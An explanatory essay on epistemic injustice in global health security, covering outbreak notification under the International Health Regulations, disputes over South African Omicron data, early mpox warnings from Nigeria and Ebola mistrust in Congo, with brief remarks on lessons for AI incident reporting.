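# Epistemic Injustice in Global Health Security and Its Lessons for International AI Risk Reporting

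## How countries report disease outbreaks and what epistemic injustice means

A government whose laboratories find a dangerous pathogen must decide whether to tell the rest of the world. Other governments must then decide whether to believe the report and how to treat the country that made it. Global health security, the part of international health policy concerned with detecting and containing threats that cross borders, depends on these decisions. Critics of the field argue that outsiders discount what people in poorer countries know and punish their governments for reporting. The best-known example is the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. Some critics describe the problem as epistemic injustice, a philosopher's term for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

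### From detection to notification

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding treaty rules that require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, of serious health events and to limit their own restrictions on travel and trade. By December 2025, 197 states were parties to them. Amendments adopted in 2024 adjusted the 2005 version but kept its basic system.

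The process starts inside the country. Clinics and local health offices pass word of unusual illness or deaths upward, and national officials have 48 hours to assess any urgent report, using a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases skip most of the chart. As Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, explain, a single case of smallpox, poliomyelitis, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or human influenza of a new subtype goes straight to WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

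- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Because of the last question, a government has a stronger duty to report when it expects other countries to close their borders, which is also when reporting will harm it most.

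The chart makes a wide range of events reportable. Investigators in the United Kingdom tested a draft of it on 30 events that the surveillance bulletin for England and Wales had published in 2003. Twelve would have been reportable, including every event that the investigators considered a potential international emergency. Baker and Fidler, who describe the test, expected that most notified events would never become emergencies. So if each notification carries some risk of a border closure, governments take most of that risk by reporting outbreaks that turn out to be minor.

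Confidentiality reduces the risk somewhat. WHO may not make a state's notification generally available to other states until certain conditions hold, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the country lacks the capacity to contain the disease. WHO must then consult the government but does not need its consent.

The Regulations also provide for governments that do not report outbreaks. WHO may consider reports from other sources, including other governments and non-governmental organisations, but before acting on one it must ask the state concerned to verify it. The state has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

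### The emergency alert and the limits on travel bans

The highest alert under the 2005 rules was the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC); the 2024 amendments added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO Director-General decides whether an event qualifies, advised by a panel of outside experts called the Emergency Committee. The affected government gives its view first and may address the committee, but it cannot postpone the committee's meeting or veto the decision. Once a PHEIC exists, the Director-General issues non-binding temporary recommendations on matters such as screening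 and travel.

Governments often want to go further than WHO recommends. Article 43 allows additional measures, such as entry bans, under certain conditions. A measure must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of protection. The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence of a risk to health and any specific guidance from WHO. Where the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on whatever information is available. If the measure turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the government must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its health rationale. It must also review the measure within three months.

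The *Stellenbosch Consensus* on Article 43 (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) describes countries as exercising their sovereignty when they take such measures. The article does not specify what level of protection is "appropriate", so a government that will accept almost no risk can argue for almost any ban. WHO may ask it to reconsider, and the affected country may request consultations, but arbitration is possible only if both sides have accepted it. The Regulations set no penalty for an unjustified ban or for concealing an outbreak. But a country that reports an outbreak honestly can lose its flights within hours, and its main recourse is to request consultations afterwards.

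### Notification in return for restraint

These rules rest on a bargain in which states report outbreaks promptly and, in return, other states hold back from restricting travel and trade. Bates, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, trace it to 1851, when governments held the first international sanitary conference to coordinate action on cholera. They wanted both protection from the disease and open trade routes. The legal scholar David Fidler calls the resulting arrangement the "classical regime". Its two principles, notification and limits on measures that harm trade, have survived every later revision.

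WHO's member states combined the older conventions into a single set of regulations in 1951 and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969. By the 1990s the regulations had stopped working. After smallpox was eradicated, they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could use only information from governments, so a government could block the system by not reporting an outbreak. Baker and Fidler list fear of political and economic harm among the causes of poor reporting under the 1969 rules. WHO began revising the regulations in 1995.

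SARS then emerged in China, which was reluctant to report it. The old rules did not cover the new disease, so China had no duty to do so. At the peak of the outbreak in 2003, Bates and colleagues write, 110 countries had some kind of travel restriction on China. Both halves of the bargain had failed. But the restrictions fell on a government that had held information back, so SARS is a poor example of a country suffering for being open.

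The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the revised Regulations on 23 May 2005, and states had to apply the new notification duty from June 2007. To address unreported outbreaks, the revision replaced the short list of diseases with a test that covers any dangerous event. It also let WHO use information from sources other than governments, which made concealment less likely to succeed. The conditions in Article 43 were supposed to reduce the harm that states faced for reporting honestly.

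Bates and colleagues conclude from a handful of prominent outbreaks that states have rarely, if ever, upheld the bargain. Those cases are fair evidence that it fails when the stakes are high, but weak evidence about the many notifications that passed without any border closing. They also point out that the countries experts expect to report new pathogens tend to be poorer and are often former colonies, while the countries most likely to impose restrictions tend to be richer and are often former imperial powers. Because the burden falls unequally, critics can accuse the system of injustice as well as poor incentives.

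### Fricker's two forms of epistemic injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) starts from the duty to believe a speaker in proportion to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who is believed less than that suffers a credibility deficit, which is a testimonial injustice if the hearer's prejudice causes it. Suppose a woman tells an emergency doctor that her pain is severe, but he assumes that women exaggerate and sends her home without the examination her symptoms call for. He has wronged her as someone who knows something, and he has missed a fact he needed.

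Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who looks up another ethicist online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in their field, she therefore gives his view less weight than it deserves. In Fricker's view, this is an innocent mistake that does him no injustice, and it would still do him none if the search had been careless. By this reasoning, an official who doubts an outbreak report because the laboratory's test often gives false positives does the scientists there no injustice, even if the outbreak proves real. Anyone who alleges testimonial injustice in global health must therefore show that the report received less belief than the evidence supported and that prejudice was the reason.

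Fricker calls testimonial injustice systematic when it comes from a prejudice that affects people across many parts of their lives, as racial prejudice does in work, education and the courts. Referees at a science journal who look down on a particular research method may also treat an author unjustly, but their prejudice does not affect the rest of the author's life. Fricker's main example of systematic injustice is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury convicts of rape against the evidence. She insists that the jurors really do disbelieve him, rather than convicting a man they privately think is innocent. This distinction matters for outbreaks because a government that bans flights from a country may have completely believed that country's report.

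Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, concerns the concepts people have for describing their experiences rather than whether they are believed. *Epistemic injustice in climate health research* (Wild, Capon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a disadvantage that marginalised groups face in understanding and communicating their experiences, because others have excluded them from shaping the ideas that everyone uses. In the standard example, a secretary before the 1970s whose manager kept touching her had no term like "sexual harassment" to write on a complaint form. She could describe each incident, but a personnel officer would have recorded it as flirting or bad manners. The officer need not have been prejudiced against her in particular, because the problem lay in the shared vocabulary, which women had had little say in shaping.

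### From individuals to institutions

The hearers in Fricker's examples are mostly individuals, such as a juror, a referee or a future father-in-law. Outbreak reports pass between ministries and international agencies, so her idea has to be extended to institutions. Himani Bhakuni and Seye Abimbola (2021) made much of that extension in *Epistemic injustice in academic global health*, a Viewpoint article in *The Lancet Global Health*. They argue that systems for producing knowledge are social systems with prejudices of their own, which can lower the credibility of whole groups or exclude them from shaping shared concepts. They prefer the term "interpretive" to "hermeneutical" because it is more accessible.

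They look for these wrongs in two places, which they call the pose and the gaze. The pose is the standpoint from which someone produces knowledge. In international research teams, for instance, local scientists may collect samples and do fieldwork while foreign colleagues analyse the data and build the theories. The gaze is the audience that the producer has in mind. A researcher may justify a study by pointing to "a gap in the literature" when health workers have understood the matter for years from daily practice. Under this convention the health workers' knowledge doesn't count, even if the researcher bears them no ill will.

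When a convention causes the wrong, it is harder to tell prejudice from inertia or from a sensible standard of evidence, so Fricker's distinction between injustice and honest error becomes less clear. Bhakuni and Abimbola give examples and arguments but do not measure how often the wrongs occur, and they acknowledge that philosophers and empirical researchers still have to work out where epistemic injustice in global health research begins and ends.

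Bhakuni and Abimbola also disagree with Fricker about credibility excess, which means believing some speakers more than they deserve. Fricker holds that credibility is not generally scarce, so giving one speaker too much need not leave another with too little, and a single case of excess is not a testimonial injustice. Bhakuni and Abimbola reply that a dominant group's excess can deprive a marginalised group of credibility. They seem right about authorship, since a paper has only one first author. Their point is weaker for outbreak reports, because WHO can believe both a ministry in Kinshasa and a laboratory in Atlanta, but it is stronger where officials have time to hear only a few experts.

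In an essay published by the University of Oslo, Abimbola extends the argument to global health governance. He takes three meanings of that term from the scholars Kelley Lee and Adam Kamradt-Scott and finds epistemic injustice in each. The first covers the institutions that govern health in a globalised world, including WHO. Abimbola holds that they work within knowledge systems centred on the West and biased towards what distant, dominant groups value. The second covers institutions outside health that still affect it. His example is the academic publishing industry, which he accuses of raising barriers to entry for local journals and branding them as predatory. The third is normative and concerns which arrangements would achieve goals such as health equity. Here, Abimbola argues that governing institutions should take responsibility for how people produce, share and use knowledge.

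His examples come from research and publishing, and he does not discuss outbreak notification. But both of Fricker's forms of epistemic injustice could arise under the IHR. WHO has to weigh a government's account against rumours and rival reports, and a state considering a ban has to weigh evidence from the country it may cut off. Prejudice could make either of them less willing to believe what they are told. The four questions in Annex 2 rely on shared concepts, which may suit some countries' health problems better than others'.

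People who design reporting rules for artificial intelligence look to this history because it offers decades of experience in deciding which events a party must disclose. For example, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew on the IHR's list of always-notifiable diseases when they chose which AI incidents should trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed harm. The designers of AI reporting rules also face a similar incentive problem, since a company or government that reports an AI failure may suffer for it. India's guidelines already allow reports to a national AI incident database without any threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

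## Discounted testimony from low-income countries

Whether a hearer committed testimonial injustice depends on the evidence the hearer had at the time, and two innocent attitudes can look like prejudiced disbelief from outside. The first is ordinary caution about what to do. An official may believe a reassuring report and still prepare for the worst, because more people would die if the official acted on a false report than if the official ignored a true one. The second is doubt about the quality of the data, which is fair if the flaw is real and matters as much as the official thinks.

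### Fair doubt and prejudiced doubt in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how much a report should change a hearer's mind. It is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The hearer multiplies the claim's earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose officials put the odds that a new variant is milder at 1 to 1. Scientists abroad then report that it is milder, and they would be four times more likely to report this if it were true than if it were false. The report should raise the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. One official notices that the patients were unusually young, which is a good reason to discount the report, so she halves the ratio to 2 and her belief rises only to 67%. Another official does the scientists an injustice by assuming that scientists in their country are careless.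 He treats the ratio as 1.2, so his belief rises only to 55%.

An outsider cannot see these numbers, and both officials may say that it is too early to tell. Further reports can help to separate them:

| How the official treats each report | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one report | Belief after three independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 4 | 80% | 98% |
| Fair doubt | 2 | 67% | 89% |
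| Prejudiced discount | 1.2 | 55% | 63% |

The fair doubter is soon nearly convinced, while the prejudiced one barely changes his mind. This difference helps tell them apart only if the reports are independent. If all three describe the same young population, the fair doubter has good reason not to count them as three separate pieces of evidence, and she will look stubborn too.

An outsider can also check whether the official gives a specific reason for discounting the testimony and stops discounting it once someone addresses that reason. A better check is how the same official treats equally flawed evidence from a richer country or from their own country.

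### The dispute over Omicron's severity

British advisers readily believed South Africa's first reports about Omicron. Scientists there announced the variant on 25 November 2021. Four days later the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, commended its South African colleagues (*SAGE 97 minutes*, 2021). On 7 December the group judged British data broadly consistent with early indications from South Africa and said decision makers would need to consider measures urgently (*SAGE 98 minutes*, 2021).

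The dispute was about good news from South Africa, where doctors and scientists began to say in early December that far fewer patients were going to hospital or dying than in the wave caused by Delta, the previous dominant variant. Much of the evidence was anecdotal at first. Then Discovery Health, the country's largest private health insurance administrator, released an analysis of 211,000 test results, 78,000 of them from the first weeks of Omicron. According to a summary by the campaign Make Medicines Affordable, the analysis found that the Pfizer vaccine was only 33% effective against infection but 70% effective against hospital admission.

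On 15 December, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, urged "really serious caution" about the hospital reports (The National, *England's chief medical officer warns Omicron hospital cases could surge*, 2021). The next day he told members of parliament that he accepted South Africa was seeing fewer hospitalisations than in its last wave, but was not sure this meant the virus was milder (Health and Social Care Committee, *Omicron variant update*, 2021). Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said more bluntly that people should set the idea of a milder virus "on one side" (Medical Brief, *UK slammed for 'baffling' response to SA expertise*, 2022).

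In January 2022 the BBC's *Was South Africa ignored over mild Omicron evidence?* reported the views of three South African scientists. Shabir Madhi, a vaccine expert at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that rich countries accepted bad news from South Africa but were sceptical of good news, and he called this racism. Salim Karim, a former head of the government's COVID-19 advisory committee, complained that others had questioned the rigour of the research, but conceded that Omicron's many mutations may have contributed to the caution. Marta Nunes, a senior researcher at Madhi's university, stood by the predictions she and her colleagues had made in early December and said that Omicron was dramatically less severe.

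Officials' most common reason for doubt was that South Africans are on average 17 years younger than Britons. Madhi replied that South Africans are also less healthy, with more HIV and obesity. South Africa had suffered about 480 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic, more than double the British figure, though nobody had confirmed how many were due to COVID-19. Age alone also cannot explain why the Omicron wave filled fewer hospital beds than the Delta wave, because the population was just as young during both. *Leading South African COVID scientist accuses West of racism* (Meyer, 2022) reports that South African scientists had also noticed milder illness in older patients from the start.

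Prior infection was a better reason, because immunity did change between the waves. Many South Africans had caught Delta, and their antibodies might have kept them out of hospital even if Omicron was no milder than Delta. South Africans raised this possibility themselves. Ryan Noach, the head of Discovery Health, warned that immunity could confound his company's figures, in a statement that a British scientist quoted to the Science Media Centre. South Africa's health minister, Joe Phaahla, made a similar point, according to CIDRAP's *Uncertainty swirls around Omicron COVID-19 severity*.

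But this mattered less for Britain than it seemed. Angelique Coetzee, who chaired the South African Medical Association, pointed out that Britons had far more protection from vaccines. According to Medical Brief, 83% of people in the United Kingdom had had two doses and 61% a booster, while fewer than one in three South Africans were fully vaccinated. If immunity was keeping South Africans out of hospital, it could do the same for Britons. On 22 December the Imperial College COVID-19 response team (2021) estimated that people with at least two doses were still substantially protected against hospitalisation.

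Timing was also a problem, because people fall ill some time after infection and hospitals report admissions later still. *SAGE 99 minutes* (2021), from 16 December, estimated that British records showed only about a tenth of actual Omicron admissions and called the apparently low total misleading. A preliminary South African analysis had found the Omicron wave less severe than earlier ones, but the difference shrank when researchers compared Omicron with other variants within the same wave. Susan Hopkins of the UK Health Security Agency told the parliamentary committee that her agency needed about 250 hospital patients to compare Omicron with Delta but had 15 confirmed cases.

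So British officials were also discounting British data, which counts against prejudice as the explanation. SAGE's modelling group, SPI-M-O, did much the same in its *Consensus statement on COVID-19* of 22 December 2021, which weighed estimates from South Africa, Scotland and England together and found it extremely difficult to draw precise conclusions from any of them. The difference in treatment that Madhi noticed was real, but the stakes can explain it. With infections doubling every two days, a false alarm about spread would have done little harm, while false reassurance about severity could have led to overwhelmed hospitals.

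Other evidence reflects less well on the officials. In a note of a December meeting, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), advisers discussed how much milder Omicron would have to be to offset its faster spread. They thought a reduction that large "highly unlikely", a firmer view than Whitty's position that nobody yet knew. On 21 December South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases released its *Early assessment of clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* (2021). Its scientists estimated that people with Omicron had about 80% lower odds of hospital admission than people who caught other variants in the same weeks, but found no clear difference among patients already in hospital. SAGE's members could read the paper before they met on 23 December, but they did not discuss it. According to *SAGE 101 Final minutes*, they concluded at that meeting from "multiple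 analyses" that Omicron was probably less severe in itself than Delta.

In January 2022 the Health Security Agency still had no plans to model English admissions on South African rates. A minister's reply to the member of parliament John Redwood, which Redwood published as *Modelling the potential impact of the omicron covid-19 variant* (2022), cited differences in demographics, other illnesses, past infection and vaccination. These differences are good reasons to adjust the South African rates but weaker reasons not to use them at all, although by then the agency was working on English estimates.

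Later research supported the South Africans on the main point. In March 2022, Tommy Nyberg and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on about 1.5 million English cases. After adjusting for age, vaccination and other factors, they found that the risk of hospital admission was 59% lower with Omicron than with Delta, and the risk of death was 69% lower. The officials had been right that immunity mattered. *SAGE 103 Minutes* (2022) records that in parts of the United States and Europe with less immunity, hospital admissions had risen more in line with infections.

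The charge of excessive doubt is therefore stronger against some people than others. Whitty accepted what South African doctors had seen and withheld judgement on what it meant for Britain, which was defensible in mid-December. Johnson's proposal to give the evidence no weight was unjustified. Neither man's words show that prejudice caused his doubt. Coetzee, who had as much reason as anyone to feel slighted, told *The Telegraph* that she blamed politicians' arrogance rather than xenophobia.

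### Early warnings about sexual transmission of mpox

In September 2017 Dimie Ogoina, an infectious disease specialist at a teaching hospital in southern Nigeria, examined an 11-year-old boy with the country's first recognised case of mpox, then called monkeypox, in almost four decades. The patients who followed did not fit the textbook description of a disease that people, mostly children, caught from animals and that soon died out. *The 2017 human monkeypox outbreak in Nigeria* (Ogoina, Izibewule and colleagues, 2019) described 21 confirmed or probable cases with a median age of 29, of whom 17 were male. A substantial number were young adults with genital ulcers. The researchers called sexual transmission "plausible" in some patients but not established, and asked for more study of genital secretions.

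In Michigan Public's *He discovered the origin of the monkeypox outbreak* (2022), Ogoina says someone at an international meeting told him not to mention sexual transmission. The Pulitzer Center's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024) quotes a reviewer who in 2019 called it "quite reckless" to speculate about sexual transmission when the literature held no epidemiological data on it. Under that standard, no one could suggest a new route of transmission until epidemiological data on it had been published.

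These reactions made Ogoina and his co-author Adesola Yinka-Ogunleye cautious, and they did not raise the possibility until page eight of their paper. This may be an example of what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls "testimonial smothering", in which speakers cut short what they say because they expect the audience to mishandle it in ways that harm the speakers. But researchers also play down an idea when they have little evidence for it, and both reasons may have applied here.

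Doucleff (2022) reports that Nigerian health officials would not listen to Ogoina either. Yinka-Ogunleye, who led the investigation for the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control, was also unsure, because the virus spreads through other kinds of contact and on shared objects too. Ogoina remembers the scepticism abroad as particularly strong. Gay sex is a crime in Nigeria, which gave patients reason to keep quiet, and Ogoina admits that he did not think to ask men whether they had sex with men.

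Popular accounts tend to overstate how much he knew. For decades, researchers had watched outbreaks fade, and *Reemergence of Human Monkeypox in Nigeria, 2017* associated the West African type of the virus with limited spread between people. His own 2019 paper described the outbreak as contained. He now says his warnings were subdued and that the evidence "wasn't all that convincing".

In May 2022 mpox began to spread rapidly in Europe, mainly among men who have sex with men. Geneticists traced the outbreak to Nigeria, where the virus had been passing between people since at least 2017. In 2023 Ogoina published convincing evidence from 16 patients of heterosexual transmission. *Mpox Epidemiology and Risk Factors, Nigeria, 2022* also supported Yinka-Ogunleye's doubt. It linked infection to both sexual contact with a suspected case (odds ratio 2.81) and nonsexual contact (odds ratio 5.50),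 though the second estimate is very imprecise.

In 2019, the evidence justified investigating whether mpox was spreading through sex, though not concluding that it was. Even an official who gave the idea a one-in-five chance should have had investigators ask every patient about recent sexual partners, because the question was easy to ask and the answer mattered a great deal. But Ogoina says he was the only one looking. Between 2018 and 2021, four other countries reported nine cases in travellers from Nigeria, three of them men with genital lesions, and nobody made the connection. In Gavi's *How African scientific sleuths spotted the signs*, Yinka-Ogunleye says the world should have investigated more.

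Nobody knows whether the reviewer would have written the same about a hospital in London. The idea came from Nigeria, but it was also new, and reviewers are often hard on new ideas.

### Experiments that change only the source

Experimenters can settle such questions by giving people the same research under different names. Matthew Harris and colleagues did this in *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research* (2017). They asked English clinicians to rate four published abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked again four weeks later. Between the two rounds they switched the authors' supposed institutions between rich and poor countries, without telling the participants. The 347 clinicians who finished both rounds rated the same abstracts higher when they appeared to come from a rich country. Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*,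 give the average differences:

| What the clinicians rated | Gain from a rich-country label (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 1.35 | −0.06 to 2.76 |
| Relevance to their practice | 4.50 | 3.16 to 5.83 |
| Likelihood of recommending it to a colleague | 3.05 | 1.77 to 4.33 |

The effect was smallest, and possibly zero, on ratings of the strength of the evidence, the measure closest to testimonial injustice. Lower relevance ratings are harder to interpret, because English doctors may reasonably expect a trial in a very different health system to be less informative about their own patients. British officials made a similar argument about South African admissions. But a clinician who finds a study irrelevant is unlikely to pass it on, so her colleagues may not learn what it found.

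An American version gave weaker results. Harris and colleagues (2015) invited staff at every accredited school of public health in the United States, and 899 took part, a response rate of 9.8%. A rich-country label helped only one of the four abstracts, and only in whether readers would refer it to a peer. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, which summarises those results, extended the test to more disciplines and found weak evidence of such bias.

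Skopec and colleagues searched for controlled experiments of this kind and found only three. In one, reviewers for a computer science conference favoured papers from top universities when they could see who the authors were, but coming from the United States did not in itself give a paper an advantage. Prestige may therefore explain some of what looks like bias against countries. Bias towards prestige would still disadvantage scientists in poorer countries, since few of them work at famous universities.

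In francophone Africa, the messenger mattered less predictably. In *When the messenger is more important than the message*, Fillol, McSween-Cadieux and colleagues (2022) gave 233 people who worked on health in or with the region one of seven versions of a policy brief on containing infectious diseases, identical except for the named author. Six versions named a donor, a university or an office of an international organisation, either African or from Europe or North America, and the seventh named no author.

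Overall, neither the type of organisation nor its location made a significant difference. But when the researchers looked at each type separately, readers rated the African university's brief 0.89 points lower for quality than the Northern university's on a five-point scale, after adjusting for readers' backgrounds. They rated the African donor's brief 0.51 points higher than the Northern donor's. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and each version had only a few dozen readers, so the study needs repeating.

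The unsigned brief's average score for quality was 3.66, almost the same as the African university's 3.63, while the Northern university's was 4.20. On these unadjusted figures, readers seem to have given the Northern university extra credit rather than marking the African one down. That is closer to the credibility excess that Bhakuni and Abimbola worry about than to Fricker's credibility deficit. More than a third of the participants had been born, educated and employed in West or Central Africa, so the African university's score did not come only from foreigners.

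The experiments make small biases plausible but give little support for large ones. A bias of a few points on a 100-point scale could not turn justified doubt into the near-total discount in the worked example. But the participants rated abstracts without the pressure of an emergency, and nobody has run such an experiment on officials reading outbreak reports.

### When a government rejected its own scientists

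Sometimes it is correct to discount testimony heavily. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and whether antiretroviral drugs did more harm than good. In 2000 he set up an advisory panel that included prominent deniers of the link. He wrote to world leaders that Africa's epidemic differed from the West's and that it would be absurd simply to apply Western experience to it. He compared the treatment of dissident scientists to the burning of heretics.

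Parts of Mbeki's argument resemble the case that critics of global health make today, and he had some grounds for it. Racist ideas about African sexuality had influenced Western writing on AIDS since the 1980s. But the evidence that HIV causes AIDS was overwhelming, and much of it came from African patients. A likelihood ratio of 1.2, which was unfairly low for the scientists in the worked example, would have been generous for Mbeki's doubts. The size of a discount therefore cannot show whether prejudice caused it.

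South African scientists were among Thabo Mbeki's firmest opponents. Malegapuru Makgoba, who headed the country's Medical Research Council, criticised him publicly. Before an international conference in Durban in July 2000, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors from around the world signed the Durban Declaration, which set out the evidence that HIV causes AIDS. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement, took the government to court, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to let public hospitals give pregnant women nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of passing HIV to their babies. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that the delay in providing antiretroviral drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths.

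In 2000, outsiders who wanted to respect South African knowledge could not defer to Mbeki's elected government without dismissing the country's leading researchers. Two decades later, they could have wrongly held Mbeki's record against the South African scientists who reported on Omicron. As Meyer notes, South Africa owed its excellent laboratories largely to decades of work on HIV and tuberculosis.

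## Whose concepts define a health threat

The disputes over Omicron and AIDS were about whether particular claims were true. But someone can believe everything a speaker says and still miss what matters because the form they are filling in has no place for it. Health institutions decide in advance what counts as information when they choose case definitions, survey questions, indicators and research priorities. The categories in AI incident schemes have the same effect. People who live with a problem but had no say in these choices may suffer hermeneutical injustice even when nobody doubts their word.

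Suppose a shopkeeper in Beni, a city in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, tells two visiting health workers that armed men are making money from the Ebola response. The first assumes that people in Beni invent stories about outsiders, so he ignores her. If the evidence supports her, his prejudice does her a testimonial injustice. The second believes her, but has a questionnaire that mentions money only in the statement that someone fabricated the outbreak for financial gain. If the shopkeeper agrees, her answer will be recorded as misinformation, and if she disagrees, there will be no record of the armed men. Training against prejudice might help the first worker, but the second needs a different questionnaire.

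### Mistrust as an explanation for Ebola

In August 2018 the Congolese government declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province with an ongoing armed conflict. A month later Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo. According to The Communication Initiative's *Institutional Trust and Misinformation in the Response to the 2018-19 Ebola Outbreak*, 25.5% thought the outbreak was not real. Larger shares thought it was fabricated for financial gain or to destabilise the region, and the researchers counted all these beliefs as misinformation. People who held such beliefs had much lower odds of accepting an Ebola vaccine (odds ratio 0.22). The international press reported the survey, and mistrust became a standard explanation of why the disease kept spreading.

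Richardson (2019) objected to that explanation in *On the coloniality of global public health*. Eugene Richardson, a Harvard physician and anthropologist who had worked on WHO's response in Beni, accepts the survey's figures but thinks the causal explanation starts too late in history. In the Belgian Congo, colonial authorities held suspected sleeping sickness patients in camps under armed guard, gave them toxic drugs and separated them permanently from their families. Much later, the mining company AngloGold Ashanti paid the warlord who controlled Mongbwalu, a gold town in Ituri province. Richardson argues that if researchers leave out this history, people's own false beliefs look like the root cause of their deaths.

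He calls the omission a hermeneutic injustice, though it differs from Fricker's standard example, in which a secretary had no word for what her manager was doing. People in eastern Congo did have a term for what they saw, "Ebola business", according to Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo Engage Communities in Ebola Response* (2026). The gap was in the responders' vocabulary. Bhakuni and Abimbola, who discuss Richardson's case, also count it as an interpretive injustice when outsiders impose their own explanation over the one local people give.

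The local term described something real. Congo Research Group's *Rebels, Doctors and Merchants of Violence*, published in August 2021, found that the Ebola response had agreed to pay both government security forces and armed groups, partly to protect itself from attack. According to the report, WHO was particularly involved in the payments. WHO denies any wrongdoing. Armed men who profited from the response had a reason to prolong the outbreak. This does not mean that someone invented Ebola, and Vinck's team, working in the first weeks, could not have known about payments that investigators documented three years later. But an open-ended question about money might still have brought up the subject.

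Evidence for the older history is thinner. Richardson cites a study by Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero, who used thirty years of French military archives from five former colonies. They found that trust in medicine is lower today where colonial doctors more often forced people to undergo lumbar punctures and arsenic treatment for sleeping sickness. This supports his general point, but the study covers French colonies, and he only infers that the same happened in the Belgian colony.

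Richardson's own interviews are harder to interpret. In one village in Ituri, his team vaccinated eight of more than two hundred people. Some people who refused the vaccine agreed that AngloGold Ashanti had helped create the conditions for the outbreak. But Richardson reports that people rarely answered when he asked why they did not want the vaccine, and that those he pressed sometimes offered the same conspiracy theories Vinck had recorded. So when he treats refusal as a learned defence against exploitation, he is interpreting behaviour that most refusers did not explain. He also writes that most close contacts of Ebola patients declined vaccination, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign that had vaccinated more than 300,000 people by the time the outbreak ended in 2020.

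A century of shared history also cannot explain why neighbours behave differently. Ebola returned to Ituri in 2026. That August, allAfrica's *La résistance communautaire complique la riposte contre Ebola en Ituri* (2026) reported that new cases were falling in the parts of Bunia, the provincial capital, where residents followed preventive measures. In other neighbourhoods, some people still denied that the disease existed or refused to work with responders. That difference needs a more local explanation, such as who ran the response in each place and whom they paid.

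"Mistrust" is also too broad for what the surveys measured. In Vinck's survey, 61.5% trusted health workers and 63.3% would have accepted the vaccine. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, another 2018 survey, covered the whole of North Kivu and found 83% and 85%. Yet a WHO survey during the same outbreak found that only about a third of respondents trusted Ebola responders, according to allAfrica's *Ebola in Congo Is Also a Crisis of Trust* (2026). The surveys covered different places and asked different questions, so all three could be right. Someone may trust the nurse at the local clinic but distrust a team that arrives with an armed escort. Of the 313 people in Vinck's survey who gave reasons for not accepting the vaccine, 71.5% feared it was unsafe and only 12% said they did not need it, so most were not refusing because they thought Ebola was a hoax.

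The choice of explanation matters because it suggests a remedy. Responders should run information campaigns if people lack information, but stop paying armed groups if those groups profit from the response. *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo*, a study based on interviews and focus groups across the country, found that even political leaders and highly educated people believed in plots. It called for "more aggressive awareness campaigns", although its finding about educated people suggests that a lack of information was not the problem. Vinck and colleagues gave better advice, including working through trusted local leaders and mediating between residents and responders. Richardson's criticism therefore applies more to how others used the survey than to the survey team.

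The argument resumed in May 2026, when a crowd burned down an Ebola treatment tent in Mongbwalu, the town whose warlord the mining company had paid. Sriram Shamasunder writes in allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that international responders assumed residents did not understand the danger, so they offered more education and corrected more misinformation. By October the disease had killed 4,000 people, and Honigsbaum (2026) reported in *Trust and the "Ebola business"* that local people increasingly saw the response as a way of making money.

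### A ranking of preparedness

Indicators can miss what matters even in the countries where experts design them. In October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It ranked 195 countries by epidemic preparedness. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2.

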